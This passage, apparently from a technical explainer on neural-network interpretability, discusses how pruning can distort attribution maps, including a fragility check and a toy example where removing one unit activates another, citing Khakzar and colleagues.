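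An evaluator can check whether the pruned network is more fragile by deleting pixels in random order on both networks. If the pruned network's probability falls much faster, its scores partly reflect fragility. The evaluator can also repeat the four cells with a second fill, because a result that appears only with black pixels may come from channels that remain in both networks.

The other risk comes from pruning the network separately for each input. Some methods search for the smallest set of units that preserves the output on one image, and treat that set as the critical pathway behind the prediction. Khakzar and colleagues showed experimentally that this pathway might not contain the units that produced the original prediction, because removing some units can activate others.

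In the earlier network $A + \mathrm{ReLU}(B - A)$, with A and B both at 1, a search for the smallest sufficient set could remove A and keep B, because the second term would rise from 0 to 1 and leave the output unchanged. An attribution map of the pruned network would then highlight the pixels that B depends on, even though B added nothing to the original prediction.

Khakzar and colleagues proposed selecting units by their contribution to the response instead, which would select A in this example. For the four-cell experiment, the evaluator should choose the channels using the full set of ordinary images and use the same pruned network for every test image. If the channels were chosen separately for each image, pruning could create a new pathway each time.
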